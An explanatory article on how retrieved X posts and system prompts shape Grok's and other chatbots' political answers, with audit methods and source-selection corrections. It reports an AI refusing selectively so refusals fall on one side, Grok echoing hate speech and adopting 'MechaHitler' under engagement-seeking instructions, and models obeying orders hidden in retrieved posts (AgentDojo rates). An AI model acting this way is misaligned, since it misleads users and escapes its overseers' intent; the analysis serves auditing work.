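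3. Let the search choose from the enlarged sets, and measure how far apart the two now are in the share of posts favouring A.
4. Divide the increase in the gap by the original 10 points.

A loop with $G = 0.2$ would widen the gap by 2 points, which would again take about 9,400 independent observations in each version to detect. Starting with a shift of 40 points would reduce that to about 590, because the loop would then return 8 points, provided it returns the same fraction of large and small shifts.

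An auditor can trace how Grok's answers spread through other accounts by archiving its replies and searching new posts for long runs of the same words, say eight or more. The auditor also needs to compare timestamps, because Grok may have taken the phrase from a post it retrieved. Some matches will be stock phrases or quotations from a shared news story. To allow for these, the auditor can count how many posts from just before each reply contain the same run of words, and subtract that number from the count for posts after it. The result is a minimum, because a text search will miss most paraphrases, and will also miss screenshots, as in the No Kings case, unless the auditor first extracts the words from the images.

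An auditor can test for the correction and audience loops by comparing topics where people use the bot heavily with topics where they rarely do. X's developer interface can count the posts that match a query without returning them, which is how Mei and colleagues measured Grok's activity. The auditor can use these counts to calculate the share of posts on each topic that come from @grok, then check whether notes, human replies or the mix of posters changed more where that share is high. Indicator also runs a public tracker of the posts that attract the most requests for Grok's verdict, with the median reply and any Community Notes. The tracker covers only heavily questioned posts, so the auditor has to find topics with little bot use elsewhere.

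This comparison's weakness is that people call on Grok where they are already arguing. Posts about a war will draw more questions to the bot, more notes and more angry departures than posts about gardening, even if the bot has no effect on the notes or the departures. Subtracting each topic's level from before March 2025 removes lasting differences between topics, but not the effect of a war that broke out later.

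Unanswered requests offer a better comparison. In late 2025, Grok did not reply to more than a third of the posts that tagged it. The auditor can match these threads with answered ones on the same topic, of the same age and with similar numbers of likes at the time of the request, then compare what people wrote next. The result is convincing only if whether Grok replied had little to do with the thread's content. Requests that Grok declined because of their content would undermine the comparison, while those it missed because of heavy traffic would do less harm. Some replies may also be missing from the data, as Wack and Warren warn about their own collection, so the auditor should check the threads by hand before treating them as unanswered.

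X could measure how Grok's replies affect threads by withholding them from a random set of threads for a few weeks. This would not show whether Grok makes people leave the platform, because users who dislike it would still see it in other threads. To study departures, X would have to hide Grok from randomly chosen users for several months and count how many were still posting at the end.

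## Choosing which posts reach the model

A developer can't decide who posts on X or what X's moderators leave up, but can influence which of the visible posts the model reads. In the formula for what a model reads, this changes the retrieval rates, $r_g$, but not the corpus. Every selection method favours some kind of post, so a developer who removes one slant should expect to add another, ideally a smaller one.

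### Switches and filters

The simplest control is to leave platform search out of requests that don't need it, such as questions about voting deadlines. The developer has to sort the questions first, and if one is wrongly sorted as not needing platform search, the answer loses breaking news and first-hand reports. The remaining web sources have their own slant, for example when publishers block crawlers and a search finds political party sites instead. OpenAI says that if a developer leaves out its web search tool, asking for a search in the prompt doesn't turn it on. OpenAI also offers a "cached" mode that searches saved pages instead of the live internet, which should make answers steadier but less current.

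For searches of X, xAI lets a developer name up to 20 accounts to search or up to 20 to ignore, but not both in one request. Ignoring accounts works best when a few of them dominate the results. It can't do much about a slant spread across millions of accounts, and posts from ignored accounts can still reach the model through quotations and thread fetches. Searching only named accounts suits a question about what candidates have said. For a question about public opinion, the search covers only accounts the developer picked, probably ones that were already well known, instead of the wider public.

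Website filters work in much the same way. xAI's web search filter allows five sites, OpenAI's allows 100 and Perplexity's allows 20, according to TanStack, which makes software for developers. Filters can also miss sites. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, sites that a developer had blocked still appeared in 13 of 213 cases, so it helps to check the retrieval log for sites the filter should have removed.

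xAI used to let developers set a minimum number of likes or views. ATXP, a service that connects AI agents to search tools, documents both settings, but they belonged to an older interface. APIYI, which resells access to Grok, confirmed in July 2026 that xAI had removed it. The current tool has no such setting. The model can still put a minimum number of likes in its own keyword queries, but the developer can only ask it to.

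A minimum number of likes would remove most of @grok's own replies, and with them much of the retrieval loop. However, it makes the answers depend on who reads X as well as on who posts there. Suppose group A makes up 60% of both posters and readers, and a post's chance of reaching the minimum is proportional to the number of readers on its author's side. Group A's share of the posts that pass is then

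$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = 69\%$$

If A's share of posters and readers fell by 10 points to 50%, its share of the passing posts, which the model reads, would fall by 19 points, also to 50%.

A minimum account age would keep out accounts created last week to flood a topic, but not old accounts that somebody bought. xAI's tool doesn't offer this either. The developer would have to search through X's own developer interface, which has operators for matching features of posts and users, and then look up when each author joined. An age limit also removes new users' posts without replacing the posts of users who left. If a thousand Democrats leave X and a thousand other Democrats join, a one-year minimum would exclude the newcomers, and the model would read posts from fewer Democrats than X has.

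Requiring two independent sources for a claim protects against mistaking repetition for confirmation. The developer groups reposts and near-copies together, counts each group once, and looks for a second source that doesn't trace back to the first. Counting accounts isn't enough, because many accounts can repeat one mistake, as with the No Kings video. But the rule also drops true reports from a lone witness, which may be the only reports available in the first hour of an emergency. It also favours subjects that newspapers cover, because a second source is easier to find on those subjects.

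### Google's limits on forum posts

Google tried restricting user posts on a large scale in 2024. In May of that year, it began showing AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes above the search results, to everyone in the United States. Users soon shared screenshots of absurd answers. Some screenshots were fake, but one real answer recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, based on a joke from a discussion forum.

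In *AI Overviews*, its account of the episode, Google lists several changes it made, including limiting user-generated content in answers that could offer misleading advice, limiting satire, and no longer showing overviews for some kinds of query. A rule about forums alone would not have prevented the other famous error, about how many rocks to eat, because that answer came from satire that a geological software company had republished on its website.

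Forum posts then almost vanished from the overviews. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Barely Showing Reddit Or Quora Citations Anymore* (2024) reports figures from BrightEdge, a search marketing company. The share of overviews citing Reddit fell from about 4% to less than 0.05%, and the share citing Quora, a question-and-answer site, fell from almost 3% to nearly zero. The article also puts Reddit's decline at about 85%, which doesn't match those shares. The timing fits Google's new limits, but Google published no figures on how many bad answers the limits prevented or how much useful advice they removed.

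The limits didn't last in that form. By July 2025, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the citations in AI Overviews, according to Fortune (2025). Google went further in May 2026, when Budaraju's *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (2026) announced that its AI answers would preview views from public discussions and social media, with the name of the creator or community. Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice* noted that Google's sample image showed quotations from forums, blogs and Reddit under the heading "Expert Advice". Naming the community helps a reader judge a post, but that heading could make an anonymous joke more convincing.

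AI Overviews for US shopping searches rarely cite posts from X. GrowByData's *Reddit gets 7% of retail AI Overview citations* counted about 5.4 million citations in these overviews, and only 760 went to X. A change in X's audience would hardly affect those answers, though a change in Reddit's or YouTube's might.

### Truth Social's narrower sources

A chatbot's host can narrow the chatbot's sources by political outlook. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social platform, did this with Truth Search AI, a search tool it launched in August 2025 that runs on Perplexity's technology. For Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025), a reporter asked Truth Search AI and Perplexity's public website the same seven questions at about the same time.

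Truth Social's search engine and the public version of Perplexity cited none of the same sources. Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven Truth Social answers, and the others were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. The public version drew on Wikipedia, Reddit, YouTube, NPR and Politico, among others. *Truth Social’s new AI search engine basically just pushes Fox News* reports another test, which also found links only to conservative publications. Perplexity told Axios that any limit on sources would have come from Truth Social, which uses Perplexity's developer interface, as thousands of other customers do. Truth Social's owner didn't respond.

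The answers were similar in most cases, even after every source was replaced. Particle.news' *Truth Social’s AI Produces Fact-Based Rebuttals to Trump’s Claims* reports that the tool said the 2020 election was not stolen, called the January 6 attack on the Capitol a violent insurrection and described tariffs as taxes.

The choice of questions probably explains much of that result. Axios asked why Trump was impeached and whether he lost the 2020 election, and even outlets friendly to him report such events in roughly the same way as others. The model had also learned about them in training. Sources can affect answers more when the question is whom to vote for or whether a policy is wise, as they did for some voters in Miyazaki and Hall's Japanese test. Axios also asked only seven questions, once each, which is too few to establish how often the answers differ. The sources it lists are news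 sites, so it tested a search of a narrower range of websites, not of Truth Social users' posts.

### Drawing equally from each side

A developer can set quotas for each viewpoint instead of removing sources. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, using 210 questions about 42 disputed topics. They added accurate documents that all argued for one side to the collection the system searched. For each question, a small classifier labelled the 20 best-matching documents as for, against or neutral. The system then gave the model two documents for, two against and one neutral, instead of the five best matches.

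Each answer scored +1 if it was in favour, −1 if against and 0 if neutral. The table shows the average score when the added documents made up about 19% of the topic's debate documents. "Instruction" means a warning to the model that its sources might be lopsided.

| Added documents | No correction | Instruction only | Quota only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
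| Against | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

The quota produced most of the method's effect. It also needed little computing time, since labelling 20 documents took about 1.5% as long as writing the answer on a graphics processor, or 16% on an ordinary processor. On a collection without the added documents, the full method raised ratings of how well answers covered the arguments by half a point on a five-point scale and barely changed their accuracy.

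The method is weakest when few documents take one side. If the top 20 results contain too few from that side, the system searches down to rank 50. If that fails, it fills the gap with the best-ranked documents from any side, so the model gets a lopsided set. Posts on X would also be harder to label than these documents, because many are jokes or questions, or only make sense within a thread.

Labelling errors skew the selection of posts more when one group is rare. Suppose that 85% of the posts a search finds come from group A and the rest from group B, and that the classifier correctly labels 90% of A's posts and 70% of B's. Of every 1,000 posts, it labels 190 as B's, but 85 of those are A's. If a developer takes equal numbers from each label, about 70% of the selected posts will come from A, even though only half are labelled as A's.

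Differently worded posts can make the same point, and similarly worded ones can make opposite points, so choosing posts that differ in wording isn't a substitute for labels. *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how people perceive corruption, where a standard method for avoiding repetition kept choosing evidence for three viewpoints and missed the fourth. Yang and colleagues found that the same method let in fewer of the added documents than their quota did, but when those documents argued against, the answers still leaned further that way.

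Duan and colleagues trained a ranker to repeatedly pick the text that adds the most viewpoints missing from the texts already chosen, up to a total of 1,024 tokens. Across four test collections, it covered up to 4.7 percentage points more viewpoints than the best alternative. They also used a stricter score, which would suit developers who require independent sources, that gives a viewpoint full credit only if two separate sources support it. The ranker needs training examples in which people have already marked the viewpoints, and these don't exist for an argument that has just started on X.

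Choosing posts for variety also reduces their relevance. The second-best post from a small group, for example, may have little to do with the question. *PRISM* (2025), a method for scoring the political slant of news articles, loses less relevance for the same variety than the methods it was compared with, but it still loses some.

### When reweighting runs out of posts

Another approach is to keep all the retrieved posts and count some of them more than others. If $n_A$ posts come from group A and $n_B$ from group B, and the developer wants A to count for a share $t$, Kish's effective sample size becomes

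$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{t^2}{n_A} + \dfrac{(1-t)^2}{n_B}}$$

With 20 posts and equal weight for the two groups, $t$ is 0.5.

| Posts from A | Posts from B | Weight of each B post, if an A post counts as 1 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| 15 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 17 | 3 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| 19 | 1 | 19 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 0 | none possible | none |

At 17 to 3, reweighting throws away about half of the information. At 19 to 1, one person's post carries all of group B's weight, and the result is about as reliable as one from four posts. If that person is unusual or an impostor, half of the weighted evidence is wrong. Weighting the groups equally also gives extra influence to anyone who poses as a member of the rarer group. If the set has no posts from B, reweighting cannot help.

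A search can easily return no posts from one group. If group B's posts make up 15% of what the search tends to return, a set of 20 independent draws contains none of them about 4% of the time. If their share is 5%, this happens about 36% of the time. It happens more often when posts from one thread arrive together.

It is also unclear how to apply the weights. A model reading posts as text has no setting that makes one post count 5.7 times as much as another. A developer can label the opinions outside the model and give the model the weighted totals, which works for "how do people feel about the tariff" but not for a summary of the arguments. The developer could instead discard A's posts until the groups are equal, but a 17 to 3 split would then leave only six posts, fewer than the effective sample size of 10 with weighting.

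Fetching more posts is usually better. To expect ten posts from a group that supplies 15% of results, the developer has to fetch about 67, which costs 33 cents at xAI's price. For a group that supplies 5%, the developer has to fetch 200, which costs a dollar. That is affordable for an audit but expensive for every question the public asks. Posts that far down the ranking also tend to fit the question less well, and if the group has left the platform, a longer search won't find its posts.

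### Tilting the search model

A developer who runs the search can also change the embedder, which scores how well a text matches a query. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) tested whether an embedder with the opposite slant could cancel a language model's slant.

For the political half of the study, they wrote 200 test questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer to choose from. The embedder picked one document from a collection of political texts, and the model chose an answer after reading it. A score of −1 means that every choice was liberal, and +1 that every choice was conservative. Kim and colleagues trained 60 versions of a small embedder to favour conservative texts to varying degrees, and connected 20 of them to each of six language models. They described the results with a straight line:

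$$R = sE + L + \varepsilon$$

$R$ is the lean of the final answers, $E$ is the lean of the documents the embedder picks, and $L$ is the model's lean without any documents. The sensitivity $s$ measures how much of a change in the documents carries over into the answers, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else.

The original embedder had a lean of −0.43. The last column shows the embedder lean that brought the answers to zero.

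| Model | Model alone | With the original embedder | Embedder lean needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | +0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | +0.53 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

The straight line fitted all six models. For most of them, neutral documents weren't enough to produce neutral answers, so the embedder needed a bias opposite to the model's. Light retraining gave embedders that bias with little loss of search quality, and took less than two hours per embedder on one graphics card.

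The equation is less useful for predicting a system from its parts. Llama 405B leaned heavily liberal on its own, but its answers became neutral when it was given nearly neutral documents. For the sum to be zero, $\varepsilon$ must be about +0.8, as large as the lean it offsets. One likely reason is the prompt, which told the model to answer "based on the CONTEXT" whenever it had a document. A developer would therefore have to measure the whole system, and do so again after changing the model or the prompt.

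The method failed completely with Qwen 2 7B, which had a strong political lean and whose answers hardly changed with the documents it was given. Picking at random from the top eight results instead of always taking the first also failed, because most of the eight leaned the same way. The political labels were also unreliable. Three people who sorted political texts into left, centre and right agreed with one another only 64% of the time, and the model that did the labelling agreed with them 60% of the time. All these models are now old, and a chatbot given 40 posts may respond differently from one given a single document.

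The bigger worry is that the correction doesn't adjust when a platform's audience changes. Kim and colleagues varied the mix of liberal and conservative texts in a small collection and found that the best embedder remained the best after small changes, but that the answers otherwise shifted with the collection. Törnberg estimates that Democrats wrote most of the political posts on Twitter in 2020. An embedder tuned that year to favour conservative posts would, by 2024, have been adding to a Republican majority among those posts.

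### Who picks the groups and the target

All these corrections require someone to decide which groups count and what share each should get. Even a split that seems obvious, such as equal shares for Democrats and Republicans in the United States, doesn't account for age, sex or how strongly people feel. In Japan, Miyazaki and Hall's chatbots had eleven parties to choose from, so dividing 20 posts equally would give each party fewer than two, and a party with 2% support would get as much space as the government.

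The alternative is to represent each opinion in proportion to how common it is, as Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*. They used a language model to label opinions in hotel reviews and in posts from a forum for online sellers, then added the labels to the search index. The mix of positive and negative views in the search results came 18% to 48% closer to the mix in the whole collection. People comparing 48 pairs of answers preferred those produced with the labels 79% of the time.

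Matching the mix of opinions in a collection didn't automatically preserve the variety of authors. In the seller forum, the share of business-size categories that appeared in the results fell from 78% to 68%. But much of the earlier variety had come from off-topic posts, and variety increased among on-topic posts. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the collection as a sample of the population, which may be false. It is false for X, so a search that matched X's posts perfectly would reproduce the slant of the people who post there and follow every change in it. To represent the public, the target has to come from outside the platform, for example from a poll, and there may be no poll on an argument that started the same day.

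The strongest objection to balance is that it can make answers inaccurate. If one group mostly believes a false rumour about a voting deadline, equal shares give the rumour half the space. Equal shares also misrepresent public opinion when it is lopsided. If 70% of the public opposes a tariff, a model that reads as many supporters as opponents may report that people are evenly divided. Balance is best suited to questions about what the arguments on each side are. Yang and colleagues tested only questions without an accepted answer. A developer would need the same restriction and someone to decide which questions are still open, a decision that can be as political as the choice of groups.

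The developer or the host currently makes these choices, usually in private. Truth Social didn't mention any restriction on sources when it announced its search tool. Publishing the groups, the target and the kinds of question they apply to would let critics test the rule instead of guessing at it from screenshots, though it wouldn't settle the disagreement.

### Owning the platform or licensing its data

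A developer's control over which posts reach the model depends on its relationship to the platform. A company that owns both the platform and the chatbot, as with X and Grok, can change almost anything. One that licenses the data can select posts after the platform's search has run. AI tools, including Claude, can search X's full archive through a connection X offers, so a developer could fetch several hundred posts, apply its own filters and quotas, and give the remaining posts to any model. A developer that uses only xAI's search tool can control just the lists of accounts and the dates.

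| | Owns the platform | Licenses the data | Uses xAI's search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change how the platform ranks posts | Yes | No, but can reorder what it fetches | No |
| Set a minimum for likes or account age | Yes | Yes, after fetching | No |
| Draw equally from groups | Yes | Yes, if the search finds enough posts | Only from lists of up to 20 accounts |
| Use private signals, such as suspected automation | Yes | No | No |
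| Switch to another platform | At a cost to its own business | Yes | Yes |

A platform's owner has the best tools for correcting which posts reach the model, but the least reason to use them. Evidence that X's posts are too lopsided to rely on would hurt X as well as Grok, and an owner can gain from sending users to its own platform. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit found signs that Meta's chatbot steers users this way, but found none for Grok. A company that licenses posts has less at stake in any one platform, but it depends on a contract. X could raise its prices or tighten its rules, and a correction that needs 200 posts per question would be among the first things to become too expensive.

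A company that licenses a platform's posts may use them much more in one product than in another. Google's partnership with Reddit gives it direct access to new posts every day, according to TechRound. In January 2026, Reddit accounted for 44% of the social media citations in Google's AI Overviews but 5% of those in Google's Gemini, according to figures from the marketing company Tinuiti reported by MediaPost. The difference comes from how Google selects sources for each product.

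The way a chatbot selects sources can also change much faster than a platform's audience. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations averaged 3.83% from mid-July to August 7, 2026, and 0.52% in mid-August, according to the tracking company Promptwatch. Over the same period, Reddit's share fell much less at Google, by 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. Promptwatch thinks OpenAI probably changed how ChatGPT selects sources, but it can't rule out a fault in its own data. If OpenAI did, the change reduced the influence of Reddit's users on ChatGPT by more than four-fifths within weeks, without any of them having to leave Reddit.

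## Instructing the model how to treat the posts it reads

After the search returns posts, a developer can still influence how much they affect the chatbot's answer. In the test that swaps the posts' authors, this effect is $\beta$, the difference between the answers when all the posts come from group A and when none do. To change it, the developer can write instructions for the model, train it differently, have it name the author of each claim, let it decline some questions, or check its answers before anyone reads them.

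### Sixteen hours in July 2025

The best-known failure of such instructions began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, when xAI updated code that feeds the @grok bot. xAI (2025) later said publicly that the update had accidentally added outdated instructions to the bot's input. The language model did not change, and xAI's other services were unaffected.

The update added eleven instructions. Some were harmless, such as one to reply in the language of the post. xAI traced the problem to three lines by testing the bot with parts of the text removed. One described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led the bot to put engagement ahead of its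 values and to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have answered responsibly or declined. Another of the eleven instructions banned links and citations, so readers had no sources to check.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how Grok responded when a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok linked Jewish surnames to "extreme leftist activism". When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. It also embraced the name "MechaHitler".

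xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. on July 8. It deleted the added instructions, reran the bot on simulations of the threads that had triggered the replies, and introduced more monitoring and more checks before release. It already had a procedure for testing the bot's prompt against the range of people who use X, but the July update evidently got past it. A test of that kind also needs regular renewal, because the people who use X change.

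### The thread, the instructions and the training

The instructions probably account for most of the difference between July 7 and July 8, because the model hadn't changed and X's users can't have changed much overnight. The same posts can evidently influence a chatbot's answers much more under one set of instructions than under another. xAI published no counts, so outsiders can't estimate the size of the effect.

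The incident is weak evidence about X's audience in general. By xAI's account, the posts in the thread were what influenced Grok's answers, and the people who tagged Grok there were hardly representative of X's users. Someone could have tagged Grok under the same troll's post even on a platform with a balanced audience.

The thread doesn't explain everything, though. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. The user who asked for a historical figure didn't name Hitler either. That material most likely came from training. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that Grok's training data included posts from X, so X's users may have contributed through what they wrote long before July.

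Outside experts stressed different causes. Mahadevan pointed to the prompt, since a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, said that chatbots reflect their creators. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a prompt at all. He argued that other companies' models can't be pushed into Nazism with a small change to their instructions, so xAI must have been much laxer about safety. Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

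These explanations are compatible. Lax safety training could make a careless instruction dangerous, and the instruction could then lead the model to match a hostile thread's tone. A researcher could test Bicking's view by giving the eleven lines and the original threads to several companies' models. Hate speech from Grok alone would strongly support his view, but if the other models produced it too, the lines themselves would be the larger problem.

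Czopek describes two earlier incidents in which instructions changed Grok's answers without any influence from a thread. In February 2025, users found that xAI had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, an instruction that kept retrieved material out of its answers. In May, after what xAI called an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions about baseball and taxes.

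X's wider users did have a small part in what followed. After the July incident, people who asked Grok 4 for its surname sometimes got an undesirable answer, because the model searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. xAI therefore instructed the model not to search when asked about its own identity, in a prompt quoted by Willison (2025).

### The New York Times's tests

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper measured the effect of xAI's prompt changes on the politics of Grok's answers. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, through its developer interface, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date. The old prompts were still available, so the test needed no preparation, unlike a snapshot replay.

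heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* adds what happened just after the antisemitic replies, and FlowingData quotes the Times's summary of where things stood by July 11.

| Instructions in use | Result |
|---|---|
| May 16 | Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
| July 6, inviting "politically incorrect" answers | Grok associated the left with more violent incidents |
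| First update after the antisemitic replies | Answers moved sharply to the left |
| July 11, urging less trust in mainstream media | More than half the answers had moved right, and about a third had moved left |

On July 15, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

The answers that moved right were mostly about government and the economy, while most of those that moved left were about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The overall count is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 21 of the 41 answers moved right and 14 moved left, the narrowest split that fits the Times's description, 35 coin tosses would come out at least that uneven about 31% of the time. The division by subject is less likely to be chance. It suggests that xAI couldn't control the effects of its changes very precisely, since Musk wanted Grok to be less "woke"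 but most of the answers that moved left were on the subjects where people use that word most.

Training may explain why the prompt had less effect on answers to social questions, since a prompt adds only a few hundred words to a model that training has already shaped. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* reports that most major chatbots lean left when tested. Researchers attribute this to training data with a global perspective and to training methods that encourage "kind and fair" responses.

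The Decoder concludes that deliberate editorial choices caused the public Grok's slant, because a business version without those instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to ChatGPT's. The comparison supports the claim that the prompt matters, but it doesn't show that xAI intended every shift, and similarity to ChatGPT is a poor measure of neutrality if ChatGPT itself leans left. The business version may also have had instructions. xAI says in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it adds a fixed passage about its safety policy to developers' requests. A similar passage could account for part of the extra text that Convovo couldn't see or remove when it tested Grok 4.7.

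Some changes were fast enough for users to notice. WBUR (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates. An auditor comparing the two answers without knowing of Musk's promise might have looked for the cause among X's users.

### What xAI told Grok about its sources

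The early July prompt also instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, attributed a rightward shift in Grok's answers to that prompt update.

xAI revised the line after the incident. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the new prompt asked Grok, on controversial questions, to find "a distribution of sources that represents all parties". It also told Grok to assume bias in viewpoints from "media and X users".

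Adding X users to that sentence could matter a great deal, because an instruction to distrust only the media is in effect an instruction to rely more on whatever else the search finds. Suppose a model reads ten news articles and ten posts and gives them equal weight. If a warning about the media then halves the weight it gives articles, posts supply 67% of the weighted evidence instead of 50%. If the warning also covers posts and halves their weight too, their share returns to 50%. It is not known whether Grok discounted its sources this way.

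The request for all parties affects what the model searches for. A model that searches once for posts in favour of a tariff and once for posts against it can find similar numbers of each, even if most people posting about the tariff are on one side. That would make the answer depend less on X's audience, but it has the drawbacks of any equal split. The request also leaves the model to identify the parties, and only a log of its searches would show whether it looked for them.

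xAI's published prompts are older than the current models, so they don't show whether Grok still gets these lines. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* states only that system prompts steer the model toward honesty and truth-seeking and away from needless refusals.

xAI has still disclosed more than most of its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists xAI and Anthropic as publishing system prompts, and finds no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. But a published prompt may differ from the one in use. The wording that xAI blamed for the July replies had never appeared in its public collection, as Willison found, and the company was updating that collection by hand.

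### Whether a warning about bias helps

Telling a model that its sources are biased can make it rely on them less, but that doesn't correct the bias. Suppose, as a simplification, that a chatbot's support for a tariff is an average of $m$, how often it would back the tariff without reading any posts, and $s$, the share of the posts it reads that back the tariff.

$$P = (1-k)\,m + k\,s$$

Here $k$ is the weight the posts get, and it plays the part of $\beta$. The numbers below are invented, with $m$ at 40%.

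| | Posts 76% in favour | Posts 68% in favour | Effect of the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, $k = 0.5$ | 58% | 54% | 4 points |
| Warning, $k = 0.25$ | 49% | 47% | 2 points |

The warning halves the effect of a change in the audience. It also pulls the answers toward the model's own lean. If 60% of the public backs the tariff, the chatbot describes public opinion less accurately with the warning than without it.

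In Yang and colleagues' experiment with one-sided documents, the warning alone reduced the answers' lean by 31% when the added documents argued in favour, but by only 10% when they argued against. Their quota did much better, so a warning is best used to supplement careful selection of posts.

xAI has tested instructions against political bias too, though not specifically against bias in retrieved posts. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. A second model compared the two answers for differences in sentiment and scored each pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some or 1 for significant bias. xAI reports that its system prompt sharply reduced the bias and gives an average score of 0.36, but no score without the prompt for comparison.

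An average of 0.36 means that between 36% and 72% of the pairs showed some bias, depending on how many scored 0.5 and how many scored 1. The score doesn't show the direction of the bias, so a model that favoured each side equally often would score the same as one that always favoured the left. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a test of "epistemic bias", while the card for Grok 4.6 reports tests of honesty and sycophancy but none of political bias.

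Posts can also contain hidden orders to the model. If one post in 1,000 on a topic contained such an order, about 4% of answers based on 40 posts would draw on at least one of them. In the Grok 4 card, xAI reports that planted instructions succeeded in 2% of tests in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks where an attacker tries to redirect the model, for example into sending out private data. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives 33%. The two cards may describe different setups, and how often a model obeys an order to send an email may not predict how often it would obey an order to praise a tariff. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a newer model is better at ignoring orders in the posts it reads. Developers can reduce the risk by clearly marking retrieved posts as material to report on and by giving the model no tools that a hidden order could misuse.

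To check whether a particular warning works, an auditor can run the test that swaps the posts' authors with and without it in the prompt. With 380 answers at each extreme, the margin of error on $\beta$ was about 7 points. Comparing two prompts takes twice as many answers, 1,520 in all, and the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points. The comparison would detect a warning that cuts $\beta$ from 40 points to 20, but could easily miss one that cuts it from 25 to 20.

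### Saying who made a claim

A model can repeat a post without presenting it as fact by attributing it to whoever wrote it. In 2024, Grok turned jokes and rumours on X into headlines. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, one headline was that the basketball player Klay Thompson had been accused of vandalizing houses in Sacramento with bricks. In basketball slang, a brick is a badly missed shot. "Fans are joking about Thompson's shooting" would have been accurate, and even "several users say that Thompson threw bricks at houses" would have shown readers that the story came from a few posts.

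Attribution also helps with opinions. If the model writes "Of the 40 posts found, 28 opposed the tariff," readers can judge how far to trust the result. Forty posts can't support a claim about the public, such as "People oppose the tariff."

An attribution can be wrong. States United mentions an early 2026 study, commissioned by The New York Times, in which Google's AI Overviews often gave answers that the cited sources didn't support. Readers may trust a false statement more if it has a name and a link beside it, so a developer who requires attributions also needs to check them.

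### Declining to answer

A model can avoid relaying an unreliable feed by refusing to answer. But if the refusals fall mostly on one side, they create their own slant. *LLMs as voting advice machines*, a comparison of twelve models, shows that this slant doesn't depend simply on how often a model refuses.

| Model | Refused | Named Democrats | Named Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
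| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.7% | 45.0% | 48.3% |

GPT-5.2 refused two-thirds of the time and split its recommendations evenly between the parties. Gemini looked the most cautious, but all its recommendations were for the Democrats. The percentages fit 120 answers per model, which would mean Gemini made ten recommendations. If each party had been equally likely every time, all ten would go to the same party about once in 500 tries. However, the ten may have come from a few similar voter descriptions. The models also tended to answer only when a voter's views fitted a party very well, so the Democratic examples may have been clearer matches for Gemini.

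Refusals can also depend on the wording. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* reports that in 2024, models were particularly likely to abstain when asked which candidate was "ethical", "weak" or "incompetent". If voters' main complaint is weakness for one candidate and age for the other, a rule that blocks questions about weakness but not age protects only the first candidate. Developers can check for this by asking mirrored questions, as in xAI's bias test, and comparing the refusal rates.

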